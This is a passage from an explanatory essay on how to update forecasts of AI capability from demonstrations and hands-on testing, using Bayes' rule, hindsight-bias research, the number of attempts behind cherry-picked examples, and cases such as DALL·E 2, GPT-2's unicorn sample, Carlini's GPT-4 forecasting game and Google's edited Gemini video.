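# Updating Forecasts of AI Capability from Demonstrations and Hands-On Use

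## What a demonstration of an AI model can tell a forecaster

Many people who try to forecast AI see a new model's outputs before they see any test scores. When a company releases a generative model (a system that produces text, images, video or code on request), a few striking results circulate in the announcement and on social media, and people with access then spend some hours trying their own requests. Afterward, they often change their expectations of both that model and later ones. Working out how large that change should be requires some probability theory and knowledge of how the examples reached the viewer.

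### Orr's first day with DALL·E 2

In April 2022, OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to DALL·E 2, a system that turns written descriptions into pictures. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes this release as a private research beta. Dave Orr, a user in the beta and a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote about his first day with the system in *Playing with DALL·E 2* (2022). Each written request, or prompt, took about twenty seconds and returned ten images.

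Near the top of the post, Orr guessed that DALL·E 2 would do better with things that are easy to find on the internet, such as cute animals, digital science fiction and famous art, and worse with abstract or unusual things. He published the guess with the results, so readers have only his word that it came first, but it was specific enough that the results could have contradicted it.

Much of what Orr saw was consistent with this. DALL·E 2 drew recognisable goldendoodle puppies on convincing grass, though their front legs were a little too long. It also drew a kitten in the style of pop art, which interested Orr more because he wanted to know whether the system could combine concepts into something new. Then a reader asked for an animal looking into a mirror and seeing a different kind of animal reflected. DALL·E 2 drew good reflections, but they showed the same animal. Orr could not tell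 whether the system had misinterpreted the request or was too strongly biased towards ordinary reflections.

The misses went in both directions. People are among the most common subjects online, yet four people playing poker in a dark room did not look human. Orr suspected that OpenAI had deliberately removed most pictures of people from the training data. Playing cards came out wrong, while dice were easier. All the writing he saw was bad, even though writing is everywhere on the internet. AI Weirdness' *AI versus your corporate logo* reports that DALL·E 2 also got the middle letters wrong in all ten attempts at a very familiar sign, the one for the fast-food chain Arby's. Yet "the concept of beauty", a very abstract request, mostly produced realistic pictures of women putting on makeup, without the problems seen in the poker players.

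So familiarity helped with the subject of a picture and much less with details that have to be exact. The user Swimmer963, who spent dozens of hours using the system, describes an example in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022). DALL·E 2 could not spell, except for reliably writing "STOP" on a stop sign.

### Demonstration, exploration, evaluation

Orr spent the day on *hands-on exploration*, which means informally testing a model with one's own prompts. Users also call it vibe-testing. According to *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), they typically try tasks from their own work, compare two models side by side, repeat a prompt to see whether the answers stay stable, and keep a few favourite test prompts for reuse.

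For everyone who read the post, the same pictures were a *demonstration*, meaning one or more outputs of a model that somebody shows as evidence of what it can do. Orr knew what he had typed and how many results he had passed over, while his readers knew only what he told them. He told them a good deal, including that the amazing DALL·E 2 pictures in circulation involved "some cherry picking". He wrote that it often took several prompts to find something good, so the person posting one image might have looked at dozens.

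*Cherry-picking* means showing outputs because they are unusually good or unusually bad, without reporting the rest. It can happen without anyone intending it. Aaron Hertzmann, who develops painting algorithms, pointed out in *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* that hundreds of people were typing odd and inventive prompts into the system and that only the awesome results spread. He also described helping a colleague who wanted a picture of herself with a robot arm pouring her coffee. DALL·E 2 kept making the woman into a robot, giving her three arms, or handing her the coffee pot. They found prompts that worked after a long search through styles and results, which someone who saw only the final picture could not have known about.

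A reader asked Orr whether two images he had posted were his first two attempts or came from many tries. Orr answered that both came from the initial set of ten. That answer makes the images much better evidence, because a forecaster then knows how many attempts they came from.

In a *systematic evaluation*, the designers fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring before seeing any results, and they report all the results. The Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) carried one out on DALL·E 2 a few months after Orr's session, in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They took fifteen basic relations (such as "in", "on", "touching" and "helping") and made five prompts for each, drawing the objects and characters largely at random. They kept the first 18 images returned for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people marked the images that matched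 the prompt. On average, the judges accepted about 22% of the images.

That figure is close to a *success rate*, the share of attempts at a defined kind of task that a model completes under stated conditions. The scores behind the average vary widely. "A child touching a bowl" scored 87% and "a monkey touching an iguana" 11%, though both describe the same relation. Conwell and Ullman suspected that the first scored higher because pictures of children with bowls were common in the training data. Orr had made the same guess, but without numbers to support it.

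### Can it ever, how often, how soon

"It got it right twice out of 10 tries, that's good right?" Orr wrote of one request. That depends on what the forecaster wants to know, which could be whether the model can do the task at all, how often it succeeds, or how soon later models will do it reliably.

Two correct images out of ten are nearly decisive evidence that DALL·E 2 could satisfy that request at least sometimes, and one would have been almost as good. The main remaining concern is luck. Swimmer963 noticed that DALL·E 2 could not keep track of which traits belonged to which of two characters unless they differed in exactly one trait, and even then it might have been right only by assigning the traits at random. A correct picture of a red-haired woman beside a blue-haired one is therefore weak evidence that the system can follow such an instruction.

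Failures are much weaker evidence of what is possible than successes are. Swimmer963 spent half an hour trying to generate an image of two dogs, dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass, and never got one. That is fair evidence that the task is difficult, but a model that succeeds once in twenty tries will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and there may be a better prompt that nobody has thought of.

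How often the model succeeds is a separate matter, and the figure a person needs varies with the use. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the system fourteen deliberately hard captions and looked at ten images for each. On five captions at least one image was fully right. On none were all ten right. They declined to call this simply a success or a failure. An artist who will choose one image from the batch can judge the system by its best result, whereas a safety-critical application calls for a much higher standard. At a success rate of one in five, a batch of ten contains at least one correct image about 89% of the time, while any single image is still wrong four times in five. (The 89% assumes that the ten images succeed or fail independently, which is generous, since Marcus and colleagues observed that the images for one caption tended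 to share a style.)

The success rate also varies from one batch to the next. One of their captions described a couple in evening dress in a downpour with no umbrellas. In the first batch, which came out in a photographic style, six of ten images clearly met the description. A version that specified an oil painting gave five of ten, but when they ran what was probably the same oil-painting caption again, they got two. Someone who saw only one of these batches could have judged how well DALL·E 2 handles the word "no" quite differently depending on which one it was.

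How soon later models will do the task reliably is the hardest of the three to judge from a picture, because the answer depends heavily on why the present model fails, and the picture seldom shows that. Garbled lettering looks the same whether the cause is a deep limit of the method or one unlucky design choice. A commenter on Swimmer963's findings argued that a design choice caused DALL·E 2's garbled text, partly because the first DALL·E had produced better, though imperfect, text on teapots and shop fronts. That argument relies on comparing the two systems and knowing how engineers built them, so it could not have come from looking at more misspelt signs from DALL·E 2.

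### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3: one part for the claim, three parts against. In the odds form, which the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes' rule* sets out for two competing claims,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* calls the step from prior to posterior a "Bayesian update".

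This example uses the mirror request with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks a new image model gets such requests right either 60% or 10% of the time, and she gives the higher rate a probability of 25%. She types one prompt and asks for one image, which is correct. A correct image was six times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 3 by 6 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

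If the image had been wrong, the ratio would have been 40% over 90%, or about 0.44, and her forecast would have fallen from 25% to about 13%. If she weights the two possible forecasts, 67% and 13%, by how likely she thought each result was, they average to the 25% she started with. The average matches the starting forecast for any numbers. Someone who knows that an afternoon with a new model will leave them more impressed, whatever the model does, should either be more impressed already or be suspicious of how they plan to interpret the results.

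The formula does not take into account how striking the evidence is. If the evidence is as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however rare or astonishing the evidence. An image that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing whether the claim was true or false would give a ratio of 1. Astonishment is a sign that *some* belief was wrong, and it is useful to work out which one. Marcus and colleagues called the visual quality of DALL·E 2's images "stunning" in a report that also found relations between objects to be a particular weakness. The quality was a good reason to think better of the system's rendering, but a poor reason to expect it to put the tomato on top of the pumpkin, since beautiful tomatoes were about as likely whether or not it could do so. Selection can also bring the ratio closer to 1, because someone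 with hundreds of outputs to choose from would have had a good one to post whether the claim was true or false.

The same evidence can therefore have a large likelihood ratio for one claim and a ratio near 1 for another. If a model's true success rate on a request is one in five, the chance of exactly two correct images in ten is about 30%. If the true rate is one in two, the chance is about 4%. Orr's two in ten thus favours the lower rate by roughly 7 to 1, which is substantial evidence about how often the model succeeds.

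Failures like those Orr saw were much less useful for predicting how soon they would be fixed. In June 2022, two people looked at the same failures and drew opposite conclusions. Scott Alexander saw DALL·E 2 muddle a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid, and expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter named Vitor thought a true solution might require solving AI as a whole. The muddled picture was about equally likely under either view, so it was hardly evidence for one over the other. They bet $100 on the state of the art three years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that Alexander won, though the improvement took much longer than a few months.

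## Writing down expectations before trying the model

Bayes' rule starts from the odds a person gave before seeing the evidence. After an afternoon with a new model, those odds are hard to recover because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. The remedy is to write down a dated forecast before trying the model.

### How results come to look expected

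Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a short passage about an unfamiliar event and four possible endings. One passage described Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that reported one of the four endings as fact. Fischhoff varied which ending they got, so most of these reports were false. All the students then judged how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

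In one run, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who had read no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those who believed it had occurred gave it 38%. In all 24 comparisons, across four events, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Reading an ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while students with no ending rated it 4.3.

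Some of this could be sensible learning, since news of a Gurkha victory is evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they sounded. Fischhoff's second experiment is harder to explain that way. He told new students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than did students who had not been told it.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, came closer to a forecaster's situation by testing people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked them to reproduce those numbers. For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the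 students generally remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. (For events they thought had not happened, only 57% showed the matching error, which is too close to an even split to mean much.)

The students forgot how often they had been surprised. They later believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Yet when they recalled their forecasts, they remembered giving low probabilities to almost none of the events they believed had happened. Writing the forecasts down did not prevent this because the students answered from memory, so a forecaster has to reread the record.

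The strength of the effect is disputed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the 1975 study. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 participants, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and when they pooled all their comparisons the effect was only 0.12. Pinto (2024) added the same questions about depressive symptoms and reported the result in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent. All three attempts used the passages with endings, and none repeated the memory test, which matters most to someone looking back on a session with a model.

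*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports the bias in many settings, including medical diagnosis and patent disputes. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so people who know about it still need to write down their forecasts.

Misremembering a starting estimate can make a forecaster update too much or too little. The forecaster in the mirror example started at 25% and moved to 67% after one correct image. If she misremembers her starting point as 36%, she will move to 77% after the same image, in effect counting it twice. She may also decide that she expected the correct image all along and not update at all.

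### What a usable forecast contains

People with confident opinions about AI often phrase them so that nothing could refute them, as the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained in *You should forecast the future of AI*. His example is "AIs can never reason". He contrasts it with the claim that an AI system will never beat a human at Go, which was testable and turned out to be false.

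A forecast about a model can only turn out false if it fixes the task, what counts as a pass, the number of attempts, the judge and the probability. It also has to say how much *elicitation* is allowed, meaning the effort that goes into prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance. Suppose that someone who types up old railway timetables from scans expects that the next model "will finally be good at tables". Her expectation might become this:

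| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn a scanned timetable page into a spreadsheet, for 20 pages that she picks before the release |
| Pass criterion | Every station name and every time matches her own transcription |
| Attempts | One per page, and the first answer counts |
| Allowed elicitation | One prompt that she writes in advance, the standard app, default settings, no corrections |
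| Judge | A colleague who has not seen the forecast compares the files |
| Probability | 65% that at least 12 of the 20 pages pass |

Each line rules out a way to misjudge the result. Without the line on attempts, she could retry each page until it came out right, and a model that succeeds one time in five would look excellent. Without the line on elicitation, she could blame any failure on the prompt. The pass criterion is strict because a spreadsheet with two wrong departure times looks fine at a glance, and a judge who wanted the model to do well might pass it.

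Published forecasts seldom include every part. On her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, listed five tasks that she thought AI systems could not do in January 2026 but probably could by the end of the year. One was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of comparable difficulty. She ruled out special training for the game and limited the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, to a generic one that offers no more help than an existing Pokémon setup. In unclear cases, the model may spend about as much as a person would charge for the same work, and where a direct test is impractical, she will rely on friends who know current systems well. She gave each task a probability of about 80%, so she expects one of the five to fail. She did not specify the number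 of attempts, so it is unclear whether a model that loses the game nine times and wins on the tenth would count as succeeding.

Forecasters can also restate someone else's prediction precisely enough that events could prove it wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this with Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, and gives the restated version a probability of around 6%.

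The record is useful well after the session. In December 2024, Cotra registered forecasts for 2025. When she scored them, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She thought she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but she could not check because she had not registered clear predictions then.

### Starting from the previous model

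The previous model's results are usually the best starting point for an estimate like the 65% in the table. Suppose the timetable forecaster gave the same 20 pages to the last two models in the series. The older one got four right (20%) and the newer one got eight (40%).

To project this forward she needs a rule for what a "usual gain" does to a success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a simple one, which places models and tests on a common scale:

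score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α depends on how widely the test's tasks vary in difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Rearranged, the formula becomes

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α × (C − D).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α and D are fixed for a given test, so the same gain in capability always adds the same amount to the log odds, and so multiplies the odds by the same factor.

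On the timetables, the odds of success rose from 1:4 (20%) to 2:3 (40%), a factor of 8/3. Another gain of that size would raise them to 16:9, or 64%. Adding another 20 percentage points would give a similar result, 60%, but adding points can produce impossible values near the top of the scale. A model at 90% would go to 110%, whereas multiplying its odds by 8/3 gives 96%.

Suppose the new model gets 13 pages right. That is almost exactly what she expected, given her forecast of 64%, so it gives her little reason to think that progress has sped up, even though it looks like a big improvement on the old model's eight. Ten pages would also look like an improvement, but would be mildly disappointing.

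In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon measured by METR would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. The longest on record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimate of about 12 hours. Steady growth towards Cotra's forecast would have put it between six and seven hours, so her surprise is better measured against seven hours than five. Even that gap could have been noise, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100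 hours.

The forecaster should also choose in advance how to score the forecast. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* scores a forecast that its writer had based on GPT-3, the previous model. The forecast improvement was about 180% and the actual improvement was 197%, which the writer counted as an error of less than 9%. A commenter instead compared wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

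A projection like the 64% is only the middle of a range. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests how well simple rules predict the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Forecasts that used the average of the other agents' scores missed by 12, 17 and 20 percentage points. A model's own predecessor may be a better guide than a mixed group of other systems, but the timetable forecaster has only two earlier results, each from 20 pages. She might reasonably put half her weight on a true success rate of 65% and a quarter each on 45% and 80%. The chance of at least 12 passes is then 76%, 13% and 99% in the three cases. The weighted average is 66%, which she rounds to the figure in the table.

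The starting point should also come from the same kind of task. On one of the three benchmarks, the average for each type of task (detecting a software flaw, exploiting it or patching it) had a correlation of 0.79 with the real scores, while the average across agents did not predict them at all. The formula above ignores task type because it treats capability as a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* openly makes the same simplification, though it is not literally true. A release that mostly improves coding might not help with timetables.

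Predictions of which tasks will be harder for a model may be more reliable than predictions of its exact scores. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. The models predicted exact scores poorly but gave useful signals about which tests would be harder. If the same holds for people, the timetable forecaster could add a prediction that printed pages will pass more often than handwritten ones, and trust it more than her 65% estimate.

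### Scoring forecasts of GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) turns this kind of forecasting into a public game. The player sees a question, such as the capital of France or the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, and enters the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. Carlini built the game in August 2023 because he thought many people who spoke confidently about the limits of language models did not know what current ones could do. The answers come from the launch version of GPT-4, and he warns players that later models probably behave very differently.

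The game scores players by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A player who gave GPT-4 a 90% chance of success loses 0.11 if it succeeded and 2.30 if it failed. At 99.9%, the losses are 0.001 and 6.9. A player who says 50% loses 0.69 either way, so anyone can guarantee an average loss of 0.69 by always saying 50%.

This scoring penalizes overconfidence even when the player is right that the model is more likely to pass than fail. If a model passes 70% of a large set of tasks, a player who says 70% each time will average a loss of 0.61, while one who says 99% each time will average 1.39, twice the loss from always saying 50%.

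On average, players did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. In a July 2026 copy of Carlini's results page, the other players' average loss across all 28 questions is about 1.40, compared with 0.69 for answering 50%. Their average loss is above 0.69 on every question except the ones about the capital of France and an integral. The highest, 2.394, is on a question about drawing the word "hello" in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Players would get that score if they had all given about 9% to what happened.

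These figures do not show that the typical player was that far off. If one player in ten is wrong at 99.9%, those players alone add 0.69 to the group's average on a question, even if everyone else is perfect. The player in the July copy was practically certain on 13 questions and right on ten of them. The three misses added a loss of 6.9 each and raised the player's average from 0.55 on the other questions to 1.23 overall. Moderate errors can also add up. Another player, whose results page Carlini's site showed in March 2026, never had a loss above 2.3 on any question and still averaged 0.85.

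The players also don't represent any wider group. Anyone can open the game, and an instructor at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville assigned it to a class in place of a cancelled lab. Some players may enter extreme numbers just to see what happens. People who play now may also misjudge an early GPT-4 because they are used to much newer models. Carlini's site invites visitors to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and if he chose his own questions in the same way, people would predict GPT-4's performance on them less accurately than on ordinary tasks. The averages also cannot show whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4, since log loss treats both errors alike.

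Carlini later found overconfidence using a method that does not depend on a few extreme answers. In late 2024 he asked his readers roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For around half, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, looked at the ranges a few months later, long before he could grade them. Ranges that deserve 90% confidence should contain the answer about nine times in ten. On the programming question, they were so narrow and scattered that at most half of the readers can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. A reader with no idea could have entered 0 to 100 and been certain of being right. One question would prove little, since well-calibrated people sometimes all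 miss the same surprise, but Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it a fad.

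## Weighing examples that someone else selected

A forecaster who has written down her expectations still has to decide how much other people's examples should change them. That depends heavily on the *selection rule*, the way someone chose the examples from everything the model produced.

### One success out of many attempts

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

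1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether a new model succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) or one time in fifty (p = 0.02). She gives the higher rate a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If she watches a single attempt and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25. Her odds become 25 to 4, a probability of about 86%.

Suppose instead that the same output came from somebody who ran the task 100 times and posted one success. A model with the higher success rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but the weaker one would also have done so with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.15, and her forecast rises from 20% to 22%.

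| Attempts behind the one success | Chance of a success to show, p = 0.5 | Chance of a success to show, p = 0.02 | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

If a model's outputs for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, 100 attempts at that prompt count for fewer than 100.

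Selection weakens the evidence much less when a weak model would hardly ever succeed by luck. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is roughly n × p, as long as that product is small. A model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt therefore has only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, so a success picked from those 100 is still very strong evidence that the model's chance per attempt is higher than one in a million. For the same reason, a correct AI proof of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is good evidence that a system can sometimes find such proofs, though poor evidence of how often, since people seldom report failed attempts.

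### When nobody states the number of attempts

Most people who post examples don't report n, the number of attempts. The forecaster can then spread her probability over several plausible values, such as 25% on one attempt, 25% on ten and 50% on 100. For each success rate, she calculates the chance of at least one success at each value of n, then averages those chances, weighted by her probabilities. The averages are about 87% for the stronger model and 48% for the weaker one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 and her forecast rises from 20% to 31%.

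She has to average those chances before dividing. If she averaged the three likelihood ratios instead (25, 5.5 and 1.15, with the same weights), she would get 8.2 and a forecast of 67%. That is far too high, because the success is also evidence about how many attempts were made. If the model is the weak one, there is about a 90% chance that its success came from the run of 100 attempts and about a 1% chance that it came from a single try.

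The relevant n also includes other people's attempts. Someone can truthfully post "first try" under an impressive output, but if 100 people each tried once and only the one who succeeded posted, the forecaster should use the row for 100. Hertzmann described this happening with DALL·E 2.

Knowing who selected an example, and how much time and money each attempt took, helps in guessing n. A company's marketing staff have a strong reason to keep trying until they get something striking, and they can generate another image in seconds. A task that keeps a system busy for a week leaves less room for retries, although the company may still have chosen the example from several such runs.

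Human help can make a success weaker evidence that a model is strong, even when the model made only one attempt. Rewriting the prompt, giving hints or fixing the output can greatly raise a weak model's success rate. If help raises the stronger model's success rate from 50% to 90% and the weaker model's from 2% to 30%, the likelihood ratio for a single success falls from 25 to 3.

### The GPT-2 unicorn text

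A company can answer some of these questions when it publishes an example. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of web text. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, so outsiders had to judge it from benchmark scores and a handful of samples.

The first sample in the set began with two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued this as a news story for nine paragraphs. It invented a biologist, Jorge Pérez, and quoted him about the unicorns several times, through to the end of the story. It also wrote that the animals were named after "their distinctive horn" and in the next sentence described them as having four horns.

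OpenAI printed the number of tries above each of the eight samples, and the unicorn text took ten. Three others came on the first try: a news report about stolen nuclear material, a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a continuation of OpenAI's own announcement. A story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two tries, and a school essay on the American Civil War took five. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each.

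OpenAI explained that the number of tries depended on how common the subject was in GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on common topics, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. The samples mostly fit this explanation. The recycling sample is an exception, since recycling isn't an esoteric subject, but perhaps the angry tone was hard to keep up.

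A label such as "10 tries" can mean two things. Someone may have generated ten samples and picked one, in which case at least one of the ten was good. For a forecaster deciding between success rates of 50% and 2%, that gives a likelihood ratio of 5.5 in favour of the higher rate. Or someone may have stopped at the first good sample, after nine bad ones. The chance of that is about 0.1% at the higher rate and 1.7% at the lower one, which favours the lower rate by 17 to 1. OpenAI picked the unicorn text from ten samples, so the first reading is right there, but the labels on the other samples are ambiguous.

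OpenAI also admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", because it had chosen by hand which samples to include, though it believed they were not too unrepresentative. A "first try" label covers only the attempts at one prompt, not any other prompts that OpenAI tried and dropped. If a company tries 20 prompts once each and shows one success, the likelihood ratio in the running example is about 3, even though the "first try" label is accurate.

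Randomly chosen outputs avoid both problems. In a thread on the forum Tildes, also titled *Better language models and their implications*, a reader pointed to 500 random samples OpenAI had published alongside the chosen ones. The reader thought some were not nearly as good but still found them extremely impressive. In May 2019, OpenAI added a much larger set, with about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and settings. A forecaster can read a few dozen of these at random and estimate how often GPT-2 wrote well, without guessing what OpenAI threw away.

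### When a known selection rule helps

The unicorn text could be better or worse, whereas each result in the first example was either right or wrong. When quality varies by degree, a selected example can be more informative than a random one if the viewer knows the selection rule.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when this happens. In their basic model, an evaluator wants to learn a quantity θ, such as a student's ability. Each observation equals θ plus random noise. The evaluator sees either one random observation or the highest of k observations, and knows which.

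Suppose a judge scores a model's stories out of 100. A forecaster thinks the model's average is either 50 or 60, and individual scores are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two possible averages are one standard deviation apart, so one random story's score is weak evidence for either. The best of ten stories typically scores about 15 points above the model's average, whichever average is true, but these best scores have a standard deviation of only about 6. The two possibilities are now about 1.7 standard deviations apart, so a forecaster who knows the story was the best of ten can subtract 15 points from its score and get a better estimate than a random story would have given her.

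The result depends on how often exceptionally good outputs occur. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail than normal noise, so a few outputs land far above the rest. If a single story's standard deviation is still 10, the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 12, and selection makes the example less informative. Gumbel noise lies between these cases. Picking the best of k then raises the scores by a fixed amount without changing their spread, so selection doesn't change how informative the example is if k is known.

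The general condition uses F, the probability that the noise falls below a given level. When the evaluator sees a single selected observation, a larger k helps her if ln(−ln F) is a concave function of that level and harms her if it is convex. For the Gumbel distribution the function is linear, so a larger k neither helps nor harms her.

In the French agrégation, a competitive exam for teaching posts, a candidate draws two subjects and answers the one that suits them better. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this choice can make the exam a better or worse measure of ability, depending on how performance varies between questions.

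Pass-or-fail tasks give less information about capability when only the best of many attempts is shown. Once a weak model and a strong one have each had enough attempts to succeed once, both have a pass as their best result. A forecaster who can choose what to ask for should therefore prefer a task where the best results can still differ in quality, such as the best story out of ten.

People on social media probably post whatever seems good enough more often than they post the best of a fixed number. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation, and show that with normally distributed noise it harms the evaluator, even though picking the best of k helps. Suppose that people post only stories that score at least 75. The posted stories will average about 78 if the model's true average is 50 and about 79 if it is 60, so a forecaster who reads one can hardly tell which average is true. She could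 learn more from the share of all stories that score at least 75, which is about 0.6% in the first case and 6.7% in the second, but she doesn't see it.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the selection rule. If she sees a story that scored 75 but doesn't know how many others there were, the model's average might be about 75 if it was the only story, 60 if it was the best of ten, or 50 if it was the best of 100. Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a presenter who secretly chooses how many attempts to make and pays for each extra one. In equilibrium, the evaluator works out that number from the presenter's incentives. If the noise is normally distributed and attempts are cheap enough, she does better with one example chosen by the presenter than with any number of random ones, after accounting for the cost of examining them.

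A real forecaster is in a weaker position than this evaluator because she rarely knows how a model's quality varies from one output to the next. Whether selection helps her depends on how thick the upper tail of that distribution is. But she can still use the same reasoning about incentives. When attempts take almost no effort and the presenter gains a lot from a good one, she should assume a large k unless told otherwise.

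### Google's Gemini video

Sometimes the outputs in a demonstration are real but the conditions shown are not. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, appeared to talk with a person who drew pictures, moved cups around and pointed at a map. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* (2023) says the model seemed to respond to speech and video in real time.

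In a disclaimer, Google told viewers that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's outputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The disclaimer did not mention that Gemini never received the spoken audio or the video. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the team had prompted Gemini with still frames from the footage and typed text. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* adds that the researchers edited together successful responses.

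Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, defended the video, saying that all the prompts and outputs were real and only shortened (Windows Central, *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*). He also said that his team made the video "to inspire developers" (The Express Tribune, *Google admits to staging Gemini AI demo video*). A few days later Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Fortune).

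Even if Vinyals is right about the outputs, the video could be nearly worthless as evidence of live conversation. Gemini could have given the same answers to typed questions about still pictures whether or not it was able to follow speech and moving images, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that it could follow them is about 1.

The video was better evidence that Gemini could answer questions about still images, after some allowance for selection and help. In the map game, Gemini gave clues about a country and judged whether the person was pointing to the right one. The video seemed to show Gemini inventing the game, but the BBC found that the user had first given it examples of a correct and an incorrect answer. Google acknowledged that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" when finding an object under shuffled cups, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors,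 but it gave no success rate.

Google described its method in a blog post that it published at the same time as the video, as the BBC notes. The post was more useful to a forecaster than the video because it showed what input Gemini had received and how much a person had helped.

### Selected failures

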